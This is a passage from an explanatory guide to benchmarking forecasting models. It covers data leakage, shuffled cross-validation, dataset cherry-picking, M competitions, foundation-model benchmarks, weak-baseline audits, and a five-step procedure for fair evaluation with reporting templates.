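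Researchers' knowledge of the test period can also shape a model, even if they don't use test scores to choose it. Yae and Luo (2023), in *Robust monitoring machine*, call this "out-of-sample R²-hacking". For example, studies in the 1990s found that stock returns were easier to predict in recessions. Later researchers built models that rely on this pattern and tested their forecasts on the same decades. They may have tried only one model and kept all future data out of its training, but a forecaster in those decades would have had little reason to choose it.

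Yae and Luo's remedy is to leave as little as possible to the researcher's judgment. Their method switches between a proposed forecast and the historical mean. To choose between them, it automatically generates hundreds of inputs from their past differences in squared error, then averages three standard machine-learning algorithms with equal weights. When applied to a published combination of 14 stock-return predictors, the method raised the average advantage over the historical mean by 15% and cut the variance of that advantage by 46%. It removes only some of the hindsight, because the combination dates from 2010 and its designers knew the earlier data.

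New data provide a cleaner test. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, retested 29 predictors from papers published after 2008, using data through 2021. More than a third were no longer significant even on the data used to fit them, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. These results include the data the original researchers used to find the predictors, so performance on the new data alone was probably worse. Hindsight may not explain all of the decline, since investors who learn about a predictor can also weaken it by trading on it.

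### Shuffled cross-validation

In shuffled cross-validation, researchers assign observations to the folds at random instead of in time order. For a time series, each observation is a window with a few past values as inputs and the next value as the target. If the model uses three past values, one window uses days 97 to 99 to predict day 100, and the next uses days 98 to 100 to predict day 101. When the first window is in the test fold and the second is in the training data, the training data contain the value for day 100, which the model is then tested on.

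If a series wanders and the training set includes dates on both sides of the test date, a nearest-neighbor model can interpolate between known values, which is much easier than forecasting. It looks for training windows with similar inputs, finds those just before and after the test date, and averages their targets.

However, shuffling can be valid. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a proof, co-written by one of them, that it is valid for models whose only inputs are a fixed number of past values, provided the series is stationary and the model's errors are uncorrelated. Under those conditions, neighboring windows contain nothing more that would help the model, so filling a gap in the middle of the series is no easier than predicting the next value. Shuffling helps most with short series, where a rolling-origin evaluation would leave the first origins with hardly any training data.

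A researcher can check the condition by testing the model's errors on held-out data for autocorrelation, for example with the Ljung–Box test. If the errors are autocorrelated, the shuffled score is too optimistic, and the model needs improvement anyway. Shuffling doesn't work for exponential smoothing or recurrent networks, which must process the series in order. Compromises include using unbroken blocks of time as folds or discarding the training windows closest to each test window.

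Hassanat and Altarawneh used 15 real series, including airline passengers, river flow and sunspots, to measure how much the error estimated during model selection understates the error on later data. They chose and scored a model on the first 70% of each series, then tested it on the last 30%. When they chose among machine-learning models by shuffled cross-validation, the estimated MASE was on average 19% lower than the test MASE. With their own software, which uses rolling origins and then a separate final period, the estimate was on average within 1.5% of the test MASE.

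The 19% is uncertain. Shuffling underestimated the error on only nine of the 15 series, and an approximate 95% interval calculated from the published results runs from 35% too low to 3% too high. The difference in bias between the two procedures wasn't significant either (p = 0.1). Leakage may not explain all of the gap. Several series, such as Johnson & Johnson's earnings, grew over time, so errors in the later years would have been larger under any procedure.

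The software's separate final score was almost unbiased, but it was typically wrong by a factor of 1.46 because the final period was short. The shuffled score was typically wrong by about the same factor. The score from the rolling origins used to select the model was typically wrong by a factor of only 1.28.

On five simulated random walks, shuffled cross-validation gave error estimates that were 20% too low, and all five models it chose did worse than the naive forecast. The software's own procedure chose the naive forecast four times, but shuffled cross-validation couldn't have chosen it, because the benchmark used shuffling only to compare machine-learning models. On the real series, the software's choices had 14% lower future error, but this is hard to interpret because the software could choose standard statistical methods as well as machine-learning models.

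In the same benchmark, Hassanat and Altarawneh measured how much another leak, selecting predictors before cross-validation, can distort R-squared. They generated 100 rows of pure noise with 500 candidate predictors, picked the ten most correlated with the outcome, and then cross-validated a linear regression. The cross-validated R-squared was 0.27, compared with −0.44 on new data. When they repeated the selection inside each fold, the cross-validated R-squared was −0.33.

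### One baseline near the top and near the bottom

*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) shows how much a ranking can depend on which values the evaluator adds together before scoring. Islam and Mohammed work for Field Nation, an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians. Their data are the monthly value of completed work for each customer from January 2021 to July 2026. The company's own forecast is a simple baseline, the value from the same month a year earlier adjusted for recent growth.

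They compared how well this baseline and other methods forecast the next six months, first for the whole market and then for 1,887 individual customers. The 24 methods included standard statistical models, neural networks and six time series foundation models, with a plain seasonal naive forecast as a reference. At every forecast origin, they retrained the models that learn across customers.

| | Market total | Individual customers |
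|---|---|---|
| Methods compared | 19 | 25 |
| Rank of the company's baseline | 2 | 23 |
| Methods significantly better than it | 0 | 19 |
| Methods significantly worse | 10 | 4 |
| Forecast errors in each significance test | 126 | 66,068 |

The two evaluations also differed in their methods, origins and error measures, so Islam and Mohammed checked whether these could explain the reversal:

- With the same 19 methods and the same eight origins, the baseline was 2nd for the total and 17th for individual customers.
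- When they weighted customers by the value of their work, it rose only from 23rd to 20th of 25.
- When they resampled the customers 2,000 times, it was exactly 23rd in 1,992 of the samples and never moved by more than one place.
- With a 12-month horizon, it was 23rd of 24.

This is because the ups and downs of individual customers largely cancel in the total. In a typical month, the total changes by 7% of its average level, compared with 32% for the median customer. The same month last year is a good guide to a smooth seasonal total, but it may be a poor guide for a single customer who had an unusually large project that month.

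Islam and Mohammed also divided all 5,779 customers in the data into groups and forecast each group's total. The baseline fell steadily in the ranking as the groups became smaller:

| Groups | Customers per group | Baseline's rank, grouped by size | Baseline's rank, grouped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 6 |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 10 |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 15 |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 16 |

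These ranks are out of 19. The baseline's rank for the total is less certain than its low rank for customers, because it was first, second or fifth depending on the error measure and the set of origins. The 126 errors come from overlapping six-month forecasts over just over two years, which is about four separate test periods, as with ETTh1. This test could miss a method that is somewhat better than the baseline on the total.

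The pattern also appeared in public data. Islam and Mohammed added up the daily sales from the M5 competition by month and compared a similar baseline with six other simple methods. The baseline ranked first of the seven for total sales and last for the 30,449 individual series, each the sales of one product in one store. When they added five foundation models, one significantly beat the baseline on total sales, where the baseline fell to second. It was last of 12 on the individual series. The foundation models' training data may have included the M5 data, which would improve their ranks, but the baseline was last on the individual series even without them.

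On Australian tourism data, where the individual series are fairly smooth, the reversal was weaker. The baseline fell from first to last of seven methods, but only one of the other six was significantly better than it. This supports the explanation, because smooth series have little noise to cancel when they are added up.

Both of the company's rankings are correct. Someone budgeting for the whole business needs the first, and someone planning work for each customer needs the second. A paper misleads if it ranks methods on one kind of series and recommends them for the other.

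Other choices also changed the ranking of methods. Islam and Mohammed divided customers into four groups by how regularly they buy, and three different methods came first across those groups. The ranking by single forecasts had a correlation of only 0.39 with the ranking by prediction intervals (ranges meant to contain the actual value with a given probability). For customers who buy intermittently, the correlation was 0.02. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on 25 methods, and on the M5 data the two rankings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.89.

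Islam and Mohammed also report a mistake of their own. The company chooses the three methods with the best past scores for each customer and averages their forecasts. In the first analysis, this did much worse than always using the baseline, because Islam and Mohammed had divided the methods' errors by different measures of the seasonal naive forecast's error. They used its mean absolute error for the averaged forecast and its root mean squared error, which is larger, for every other method. After they corrected this, the averaged forecast's error was 23.5% lower than the baseline's.

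### Significance from tens of thousands of errors

The number of errors in the test helps explain why almost every method differed significantly from the baseline on individual customers. The standard error in the Diebold–Mariano test shrinks with the square root of the number of errors. If the errors are independent, an average difference of about 0.17 standard deviations is significant at the 5% level with 126 errors, and a difference of 0.008 is enough with 66,068. The same standardized difference that gives a statistic of 0.2 in the smaller test, far from significant, would give 4.6 in the larger one.

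The errors aren't independent, though, because one shock to the economy can affect thousands of customers in the same month. Treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. Islam and Mohammed checked whether this mattered by averaging the differences over all customers in each month and testing the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods were still significantly better than the baseline, so these differences were not an artifact of pooling. They were also large, with the best method's average scaled error 26% below the baseline's. In a comparison with smaller gains, the same check could easily change the conclusion.

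Pooled results also depend on the loss. LightGBM had a lower average scaled squared error than the baseline but was significantly worse in the test, which used absolute errors (p < 0.01).

For large collections of series, Islam and Mohammed recommend comparing average ranks, together with the smallest rank difference that would be significant. This threshold also shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, although they argue that the number of series doesn't affect it. It was 0.92 when they used one origin per customer and 0.37 with about six times as many results. The rank differences themselves are more useful than the threshold.

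### Choosing the datasets

Researchers also choose which datasets to include. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much freedom this choice gives. They ran seven classical methods and six neural networks on 13 common datasets by their own count, although their table lists 14. They then went through every possible selection of a given number of datasets and checked which methods could rank first or in the top three.

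| Datasets selected | Methods that can come first | Methods that can reach the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |

The papers that Roque and colleagues discuss typically use three to six datasets. By choosing which four datasets to report, a researcher could truthfully present any of six methods, out of 13, as the best. Informer, one of the transformers that lost to Zeng and colleagues' linear models, could come first on a selection of up to five datasets, although its rank on individual datasets varied from 1 to 13. Exponential smoothing and a neural network called NHITS had the best median ranks across all the datasets, and exponential smoothing was more consistent.

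These percentages are based on the most favorable selection of datasets for each method, so they show what a dishonest or unlucky researcher could report, not how often it happens. They also depend on which methods are compared, because it's easier to come first against weak rivals. Still, seven of the 13 methods couldn't come first on any selection of four datasets, so even a small selection rules out some false claims. Roque and colleagues estimate that testing on six datasets instead of three lowers the risk of naming the wrong method as the best by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still reach the top three on a favorable selection of six.

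## How often complex models win, and how often papers check

Researchers who choose their own datasets and baselines can make many methods look best. In a forecasting competition, the organisers choose both, and readers can see the losing entries' scores as well as the winner's.

### The M competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run open contests called the M competitions since 1982. In the fourth, M4, held in 2018, entrants forecast 100,000 time series, mostly from business and economics, with little information beyond each series' past values. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compares 61 methods, including 49 submitted by entrants and 12 that the organisers supplied for comparison.

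According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far-reaching contributions to the theory and practice*, none of the six entries that used only machine learning beat the organisers' Comb benchmark, and only one beat their Naive2 benchmark. Comb averages three versions of exponential smoothing. Naive2 removes the seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back.

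Machine learning did much better when combined with older methods. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) counts eight entries that used it in some form, and the two that mixed it with statistical methods came first and second. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network, and its average percentage error was close to 10% below Comb's. The six pure machine-learning entries are too few to judge a whole field, since a bad result may be due more to the entrant than to the method.

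The next competition, M5, took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Its 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of sales for 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores, along with various totals. They also had prices and a calendar of events. The organisers' results paper gives the share of teams that beat each of these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Teams that beat it |
|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 48% |
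| Seasonal naive forecast | 36% |
| Exponential smoothing of each product in each store, added up for the totals | 7.5% |

The M5 winner's error was 22% lower than exponential smoothing's. The winner and most of the other leading teams used LightGBM, so machine learning took the top places in M5 after losing to Comb in M4. The data are a likely reason, because a model could learn from thousands of similar products at once and use prices and events, which contain information that a product's past sales don't.

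Every team had the same data, though, and more than nine in ten lost to exponential smoothing, a method from the 1950s. The 7.5% is a share of teams, not of methods, and because anyone could join, some teams may have submitted only one rough attempt. Even so, a forecaster can't assume that a machine-learning model will beat exponential smoothing just because the data suit machine learning.

### Flu forecasts

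The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs FluSight, which collects weekly forecasts of flu hospital admissions from many teams. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis et al., 2024) scored every model against a baseline whose central forecast repeats the latest weekly value. Six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23.

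The models include epidemic simulations and statistical methods as well as machine learning, so the results are about complex models in general. The teams and the course of the epidemic both changed between the two winters, so the higher share in the second doesn't establish that the methods improved. Combining the teams' forecasts was a fairly safe choice, as the combination came second in the first winter and fifth in the next.

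### How far modern models are ahead

Shared benchmarks, unlike competitions, stay open to new models. On three recent ones, the best modern models beat the seasonal naive forecast by a wide margin on average. On fev-bench, which also includes strong statistical methods, they beat those methods too.

Shchur and colleagues tested 21 models on fev-bench's 100 tasks, using up to 20 successive forecast origins per task. The table shows some of their skill scores converted back into errors, as percentages of the seasonal naive forecast's error. The point score is MASE. The probabilistic score covers nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, so it also reflects how well a model estimates its uncertainty.

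| Model | Kind | Point error | Probabilistic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Foundation model | 65% | 53% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Foundation model | 70% | 58% |
| CatBoost | Decision trees, trained on each task | 76% | 77% |
| TFT | Neural network, trained on each task | 80% | 68% |
| Statistical ensemble | Combination of standard methods | 84% | 79% |
| AutoARIMA | Statistical | 88% | 79% |
| Seasonal naive | Baseline | 100% | 100% |
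| Naive | Baseline | 117% | 145% |

A 35% lead over the seasonal naive forecast is less impressive than it sounds, because that forecast copies noise as well as the seasonal pattern. Suppose a series repeats the same daily pattern, plus independent normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The seasonal naive forecast contains yesterday's noise and misses today's, so its error has variance $2\sigma^2$. Averaging the same hour over many past days removes almost all the old noise and leaves an error variance close to $\sigma^2$. The typical error falls by

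$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 29\%,$$

with no machine learning at all. Real patterns drift, so simple averaging would usually gain less than this.

The statistical ensemble is therefore a tougher comparison. Chronos-2's point error was about 23% lower than the ensemble's, and its probabilistic error was about 34% lower.

Part of that lead may come from limits on the statistical methods. To save time, Shchur and colleagues gave them at most the last 1,000 observations and a seasonal period of at most 200 steps, while Chronos-2 could read 8,192 observations. A day has 288 steps in five-minute data and 1,440 in one-minute data, so the statistical methods probably couldn't use the daily cycle on the 13 tasks with such data. The ensemble also ran out of time on four tasks, where it received the seasonal naive forecast's score. These limits affect a minority of tasks and are unlikely to explain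 the whole lead.

Chronos-2 was also faster than the simpler ensemble, so the usual argument that simple methods are faster doesn't hold here. It took a median of 0.8 seconds per 100 series, compared with 147 for the ensemble, although it ran on a graphics processor and the ensemble on ordinary processors. The networks that needed training on each task took more than ten minutes.

Covariates also helped. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, using them raised Chronos-2's probabilistic skill score from 40.9% to 47.0%, a 10% cut in error. Letting it forecast related series jointly made almost no difference.

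Chronos-2 came first on both fev-bench and TIME. Several of fev-bench's designers also developed Chronos-2, which would be a reason for caution if it led only that benchmark. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built TIME, and two of them work for Datadog, which makes a rival model.

TIME has 98 tasks from 50 datasets and scores models against the seasonal naive forecast in much the same way as fev-bench. All 12 foundation models that Qiao and colleagues tested beat that forecast on average. MASE was 66% of the seasonal naive forecast's for Chronos-2 and 83% for the weakest model, an early version of Moirai. The seasonal naive forecast is the only statistical method in the comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 12 would also beat exponential smoothing or AutoARIMA.

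A model that leads on average may not win on every dataset. On coastal temperature and salinity measured every 15 minutes, the early Moirai's error was 26% higher than the seasonal naive forecast's, while Chronos-2's was 39% lower. A forecast can also score well and still fail at what matters. In one test window, TimesFM-2.5 had a MASE of 0.66 but missed the spikes in the series, so its forecast would be of little use to someone who needs warning of them.

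Qiao and colleagues also removed series that looked like white noise or hardly changed. This makes sense for comparing strong models, but the results then come from series already screened for a usable pattern. A forecaster with unscreened data can't expect the same gains.

### A small trained network ahead of the foundation models

Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *QUITOBENCH*, tested models on 1,290 series of application traffic from Alipay, a Chinese payment platform. They chose similar numbers of series with each combination of strong or weak trend, strong or weak seasonality, and high or low regularity. Instead of dividing by the seasonal naive forecast's error, they ranked it as one of ten competitors:

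| Model | Average MAE | Average rank out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossformer, trained on this platform's data | 0.279 | 2.9 |
| Chronos-2, no training on these data | 0.314 | 3.4 |
| DLinear, trained on this platform's data | 0.369 | 7.3 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.675 | 9.3 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.695 | 9.2 |

Crossformer's MAE was 59% below the seasonal naive forecast's, but DLinear, a linear regression, already cut the error by 45%. Crossformer's MAE was 24% below DLinear's. The simple baselines had larger errors than Crossformer even on the more regular series, where the seasonal naive forecast had an MAE of 0.517 and Crossformer had one of 0.174.

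Crossformer has about a hundredth of Chronos-2's parameters, so its first place seems to show that large pretrained models are unnecessary. However, the result depends on how much past data the models could read:

| Past values as input | Foundation models' average MAE | Trained networks' average MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.455 | 0.343 |
| 576 | 0.256 | 0.293 |
| 1,024 | 0.245 | 0.299 |

More than half of the series have ten-minute data, so a foundation model given 96 values gets only 16 hours, less than one daily cycle. The trained networks, which here include DLinear, had learned the cycle from earlier data, so the comparison at 96 values is mismatched. If Xue and colleagues also limited the seasonal naive forecast to 96 values, it could not have copied the value from the same time the day before for these series. With 1,024 values, the foundation models' average error was 18% lower than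 the trained networks'.

Xue and colleagues also trained TimesFM-2.5 on Alipay data, and it still did worse than Crossformer. This is weak evidence against adapting a foundation model, because their appendix describes training from scratch, which discards what the model learned in pretraining. The resulting MAE of 0.647 is about twice that of the pretrained version without any training on these data.

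### How certain the rankings are

Shchur and colleagues measure uncertainty by resampling fev-bench's tasks. They draw 100 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate each comparison between two models. They do this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as an interval. On the probabilistic score, Chronos-2's lead over every other model is significant, but the difference between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, two other foundation models, is not, and their order reverses on the point scores.

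These intervals indicate whether a lead would hold up on a different selection of similar tasks. They are probably somewhat too narrow, because some tasks share data. For example, four tasks use the same power-transformer readings at different frequencies. Shchur and colleagues also gave every field, such as energy or retail, equal total weight, and the ranking hardly changed.

TIME reports its overall results without uncertainty intervals. Chronos-2's MASE ratio of 0.662 is only 1% below TimesFM-2.5's 0.669, and with 98 tasks a reader can't tell whether a gap that small is due to chance. The ranking also depends on the unit of averaging. When Qiao and colleagues averaged over individual series instead of tasks, TiRex fell out of the top three in most of their comparisons.

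For QuitoBench, Xue and colleagues report a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-66}$ for the difference between Crossformer and Chronos-2. They rightly add that the difference is tiny, at 0.07 standard deviations. The p-value deserves little trust, because the same 1,290 series appear in 18 combinations of input length, horizon and forecasting mode. All the series also come from one company, Alipay, and share a single test period. The main description of the data gives that period as 23 days in July and August 2023. An appendix gives different lengths, but in both versions the data end on the same day for every series. One unusual week at Alipay could therefore affect the entire ranking.

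### Data seen in pretraining

A foundation model's pretraining data may include data from the benchmark used to test it. If the pretraining data included the test period, the model could partly reproduce memorized values. If they included only earlier values from the same series, the model still had an advantage that it wouldn't have on a forecaster's own data.

Shchur and colleagues ask developers to declare any overlap between their model's training data and the benchmark. They replace the model's score on the affected tasks with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older foundation model with no overlap, so developers gain nothing by training on the benchmark. But the method relies on developers' honesty and makes some scores hard to interpret. Moirai-2.0 had overlap on 28 tasks, so more than a quarter of its result comes from Chronos-Bolt. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped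 the ten tasks with overlap for any other model, the ranking of the main models stayed the same.

Qiao and colleagues instead looked for datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because much of the data was already public. For example, fev-bench also includes the hourly electricity prices from five markets. QuitoBench is better protected because its data was private until Xue and colleagues released it. Developers can now train on both collections, so future models will need the same declarations.

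Only tests of forecasts made before the outcome exists rule out this problem completely. Shchur and colleagues consider such tests a useful complement, but the tests are impractical for developing models because researchers may have to wait months for the results.

### Audits of published papers

The benchmarks show how well models do when someone else supplies the baseline. An auditor has to collect papers systematically and check each comparison to find out how often researchers supply a fair baseline themselves.

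McGreivy and Hakim (2024) did this for machine learning that solves the equations of fluid flow, in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*. The papers in this field usually claim to be faster than a standard numerical solver. McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison:

- The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time. Otherwise a researcher can win by running the standard solver at a needlessly high accuracy.
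- The standard solver must be an efficient one for that problem.

McGreivy and Hakim found that 60 of 76 articles (79%) claiming to beat a standard solver used a weak baseline. The share among all papers in the field could be lower, because this sample includes only papers that reported a win, and weak baselines make wins easier. They also found evidence that researchers often leave negative results unpublished.

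In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) found a similar problem in search engine research. They collected results that papers at two leading conferences reported on shared test collections between 1998 and 2008. The papers reported improvements in dozens of experiments, often statistically significant ones, but there was little sign of progress over the decade. The baselines were often worse than the median system from the original public evaluations, and only a handful of the new results beat the best original automatic system. A field can report steady gains for years without getting better if each paper uses a weak baseline.

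Neither audit is about forecasting. The 79% can't be applied to forecasting papers because fluid researchers compare speed as well as accuracy, and their baselines, unlike a naive forecast, take expert work to set up.

An older audit, *How effective are neural networks at forecasting and prediction?* (Adya and Collopy, 1998), examined 48 studies of business forecasting and prediction from 1988 to 1994. It checked, among other things, whether the researchers had compared the network with well-accepted alternatives on new data. Only 11 of the 48 had both built and validated their networks effectively. That figure combines several criteria and describes a much earlier generation of methods.

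No one knows how often current forecasting papers use weak baselines. Hewamalage and colleagues regularly see the problem at leading conferences, but they don't give a count. The reruns of transformer papers cover only a few prominent models, which critics chose because they suspected a problem, so the results can't show how common weak baselines are either.

### Language models as reviewers

Authors and reviewers could ask a language model to look for a missing baseline. In *Navigating Pitfalls*, Kumar, Lones and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 20 short machine-learning programs, each written to contain one mistake. They asked four language models to list the problems in each program, explain them and suggest solutions. GPT-4, through the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, reviewed each program five times. Three smaller open models reviewed each one 25 times, at different randomness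 settings.

One program trained an LSTM to forecast airline passenger numbers and compared it with nothing. Across all 80 reviews of that program, no model pointed out the missing baseline. The models were much better at finding some other mistakes:

| Mistake in the program | Average detection rate of the four models |
|---|---|
| Accuracy as the only measure on unbalanced classes | 90% |
| No separate test data | 80% |
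| Time order ignored when splitting a time series | 44% |
| Scaling the data before splitting them | 31% |
| Pretrained model tested on data it had probably seen | 0% |
| No baseline | 0% |

The models may have failed to flag the missing baseline because no individual line of the program is wrong, whereas scaling the data too early is visible in the order of the commands. But the models did often flag other omissions, such as missing test data.

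The 80 reviews all concern the same program, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. A different program, or a prompt that mentioned baselines, might have changed the result. Kumar and colleagues also didn't count false alarms, so the detection rates don't show how useful the reviews were overall. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment can't show whether current models, which are far more capable, would make the same omission.

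## A sound procedure for benchmarking a forecast

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by making the main choices before scoring any model on the test data. The order of the five steps below matters because an early mistake, such as choosing the error measure after seeing the results, is hard to correct later.

### Step 1: Define the forecast and its score

Researchers should write down the target, the horizon, the unit of analysis, the main error measure and the test dates before running any model. Each choice can change which model wins. When Islam and Mohammed moved from the market total to individual customers, their baseline fell from 2nd place to 23rd. A researcher who makes these choices after seeing the results may unintentionally pick the version that favors the new model.

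The forecast target needs an exact definition. Many economic series change after publication as better data arrive, so *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) scores each forecast against a specified release of the data rather than the most recently downloaded version.

The error measure should suit the decision the forecast will inform. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, propose rules for testing forecasts meant for farmers in poorer countries. They imagine a minister who chooses a rainfall model for its low RMSE. The model distinguishes light rain from heavy rain well, but it predicts drizzle on so many dry days that it forecasts more than twice as many wet days as occur. Farmers who need dry days for harvesting get few usable dates. Several leading AI weather models do have this bias.

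Aitken and colleagues give more weight to claims whose target was made public before the evaluation. If the target's definition has to change later, they want results for both versions.

### Step 2: Choose the baselines on the training data

A sound benchmark includes a simple baseline that suits the series and horizon, and a standard statistical method that can handle the main patterns in the data. Hewamalage and colleagues show why the second matters. The paper that introduced Informer, a transformer, won an award at a leading AI conference in 2021, but its ARIMA baseline was non-seasonal even though the hourly electricity data have strong daily cycles. On ETTh1, 720 hours ahead, Informer's MSE was 0.269 and ARIMA's was 0.659. When Hewamalage and colleagues added terms for the daily and yearly cycles, ARIMA's MSE fell to 0.140, about half of Informer's.

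If people will use the forecast, the best free alternative is also a baseline. In another of Aitken and colleagues' examples, a government buys a rainfall model that is 30% better than climatology, a forecast based on past weather, when free models would have been 45% better than climatology. If these percentages are reductions in error, the purchased model's error is 27% higher than that of the free models (70/55).

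### Step 3: Give every method the same information and tuning

Every method should have the same past data, extra variables and number of tuning trials, unless the test is meant to measure the effect of one of these. The model card from Moretti and colleagues covers most of the inputs, but researchers should add the tuning budget and the training loss.

Even minimal tuning can strengthen a baseline. In *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of forecasts that take planned interventions into account, it raised the skill scores of three regression baselines by 7 to 9 percentage points. The researchers tried 34 variants and picked the best on the test set, so luck accounts for some of the gain. They therefore don't count the tuned versions as valid baselines.

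Every model should also be trained to minimize the error measure used to score it. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that rank models by mean absolute error (MAE) but train only their own model to minimize absolute error, while the competing models minimize squared error. When the data are skewed, this puts the competing models at a disadvantage, because they are trained to predict the mean, but predicting the median gives the lowest expected MAE.

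Whether a model forecasts the level of a series or its change can matter even more. Gogas first had his software forecast the level of 59 monthly series, and then the change from the latest value. Twelve months ahead, the average MASE of the selected models fell from 2.21 to 1.31, compared with 1.37 for the naive forecast. A researcher who forecasts changes with the new model and levels with its competitors could wrongly attribute this improvement to the new model's architecture.

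No method should have information from after the forecast origin. Hewamalage and colleagues showed why with a simulated random walk, for which the naive forecast is the best possible. Their model first split the series into fast and slow components. When they made the split separately at each origin, the model's RMSE was 5.65, against 3.46 for the naive forecast. Splitting the whole series once put information about the future into the slow components, and the model's RMSE fell to 3.12.

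A less obvious leak affects models that forecast several steps ahead directly. A 12-month model learns from pairs of one month's data and the value 12 months later. At the first test origin, the later value is still unknown for the 11 most recent pairs, so the researcher has to remove them from the training data. Gogas notes that his software doesn't do this automatically.

### Step 4: Use several origins and one final test

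A model ranking from a single split of the data may not hold on other splits. In *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a study of air pollution, the machine-learning model XGBoost beat the naive forecast at every horizon on one split, but with rolling origins a seasonal ARIMA model beat XGBoost at every horizon.

*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) sets up its test well. The test period is 359 days, the 180 days before it are used only for tuning, and all earlier data are used for training. The models forecast the next 30 days for 38 houses from 48 origins, spaced seven days apart. Before computing any score, the code checks that every method has forecast the same houses, origins and days.

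With seven-day spacing, every origin is a Sunday, so the next-day score covers only Mondays. A spacing of five or eight days would include every day of the week. The 48 windows of 30 days also overlap, and the test period has room for only about 12 separate ones.

The check that every method is scored on the same forecasts is worth copying. Islam and Mohammed could score their two top-ranked methods on only 10,341 of 11,516 combinations of customer and forecast origin, because those methods need a longer history than some customers have. Their lead of about 3% over the third-ranked method may come partly from the missing cases.

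Forecast origins should follow a regular schedule. Aitken and colleagues imagine a group that tests a flood model only around the last three large floods and finds that it predicted each one to within a day. The model had predicted ten floods, but the evaluation left out the false alarms.

After tuning, the researcher fixes every setting and runs the final test once, with several random seeds if the model is a neural network. Using several seeds matters because a single score can be lucky. The paper on the FiLM network reported an MSE of 0.727 for exchange rates 720 days ahead, better than the 0.817 that Hewamalage and colleagues calculated for the naive forecast. When they repeated the FiLM experiment five times, averaging five seeds each time, they got MSEs from 1.10 to 1.49, all worse than the naive forecast.

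A researcher who changes the model because of the test results should say so and, if possible, test the new version on later data. Aitken and colleagues add that researchers who let AI agents build a model need a way to confirm that the agents didn't use the test data. The simplest way is probably to store the test values where the agents can't read them.

The test period for a pretrained model has to start after the model's training data end. Aitken and colleagues point out that if a weather model was trained on data from the whole world up to a given year, testing it on another country in the same period doesn't test it on new data.

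### Step 5: Report every error

This invented results table is for a network that forecasts a town's hourly electricity demand for the next 24 hours. It covers 73 forecast origins in 2025, five days apart, and the network's errors are averages over five random seeds.

| Forecast | RMSE (megawatts) | MAE (megawatts) | R² (reference: training mean) | Network's cut in RMSE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
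| Training mean | 11.0 | 8.9 | 0 | 67% (62% to 71%) |
| Naive | 12.0 | 9.5 | −0.19 | 70% (65% to 74%) |
| Seasonal naive (same hour last week) | 4.5 | 3.3 | 0.83 | 20% (14% to 26%) |
| Tuned linear regression | 3.8 | 2.8 | 0.88 | 5% (−1% to 11%) |
| Network | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.89 | |

The raw errors let readers calculate any other comparison, and the heading of the R-squared column names its reference. A claim of improvement can then follow a one-sentence template:

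> On [data and test dates], [model] had a [measure] [x]% lower than [baseline]'s (95% interval [a]% to [b]%; [error] against [error]) for forecasts [horizon] ahead from [number] origins.

The main claim should use the strongest baseline:

> The network forecast the town's hourly demand in 2025 up to 24 hours ahead from 73 origins. Its RMSE was 3.6 megawatts, 5% lower (95% interval −1% to 11%) than the 3.8 megawatts of a tuned linear regression.

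The interval includes zero, so the test hasn't shown that the network is better than the regression. A headline of "20% better than the seasonal naive forecast" would be correct, but the regression alone cuts that forecast's error by 16%.

The interval should be for the difference between two methods, because their separate standard errors aren't enough to compare them. In one scenario of *Foundation or Formula?*, with 24 observations per series, Google's foundation model TimesFM-3 had an average MASE of 1.417 (standard error 0.042) and AutoARIMA had 1.485 (standard error 0.048). If the two averages were independent, the difference of 0.068 would have a standard error of 0.064. But the methods forecast the same series, so their errors probably rise and fall together, and the true standard error is probably smaller by an amount that readers can't calculate from these figures.

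A researcher with many series can calculate an interval by resampling them. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), which describes a set of open-source forecasting tools, resamples whole series 2,000 times and recalculates the errors each time, which keeps each series' errors together. The method doesn't account for events that affect every series at once, and the test has only three forecast origins, so the intervals may be too narrow. For a single series, the researcher would resample blocks of time instead.

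The report should also list what the evaluation left out. Islam and Mohammed state that they scored only 1,887 of 5,779 customers, mostly because the others had too little history. Their ranking therefore doesn't apply to new customers.

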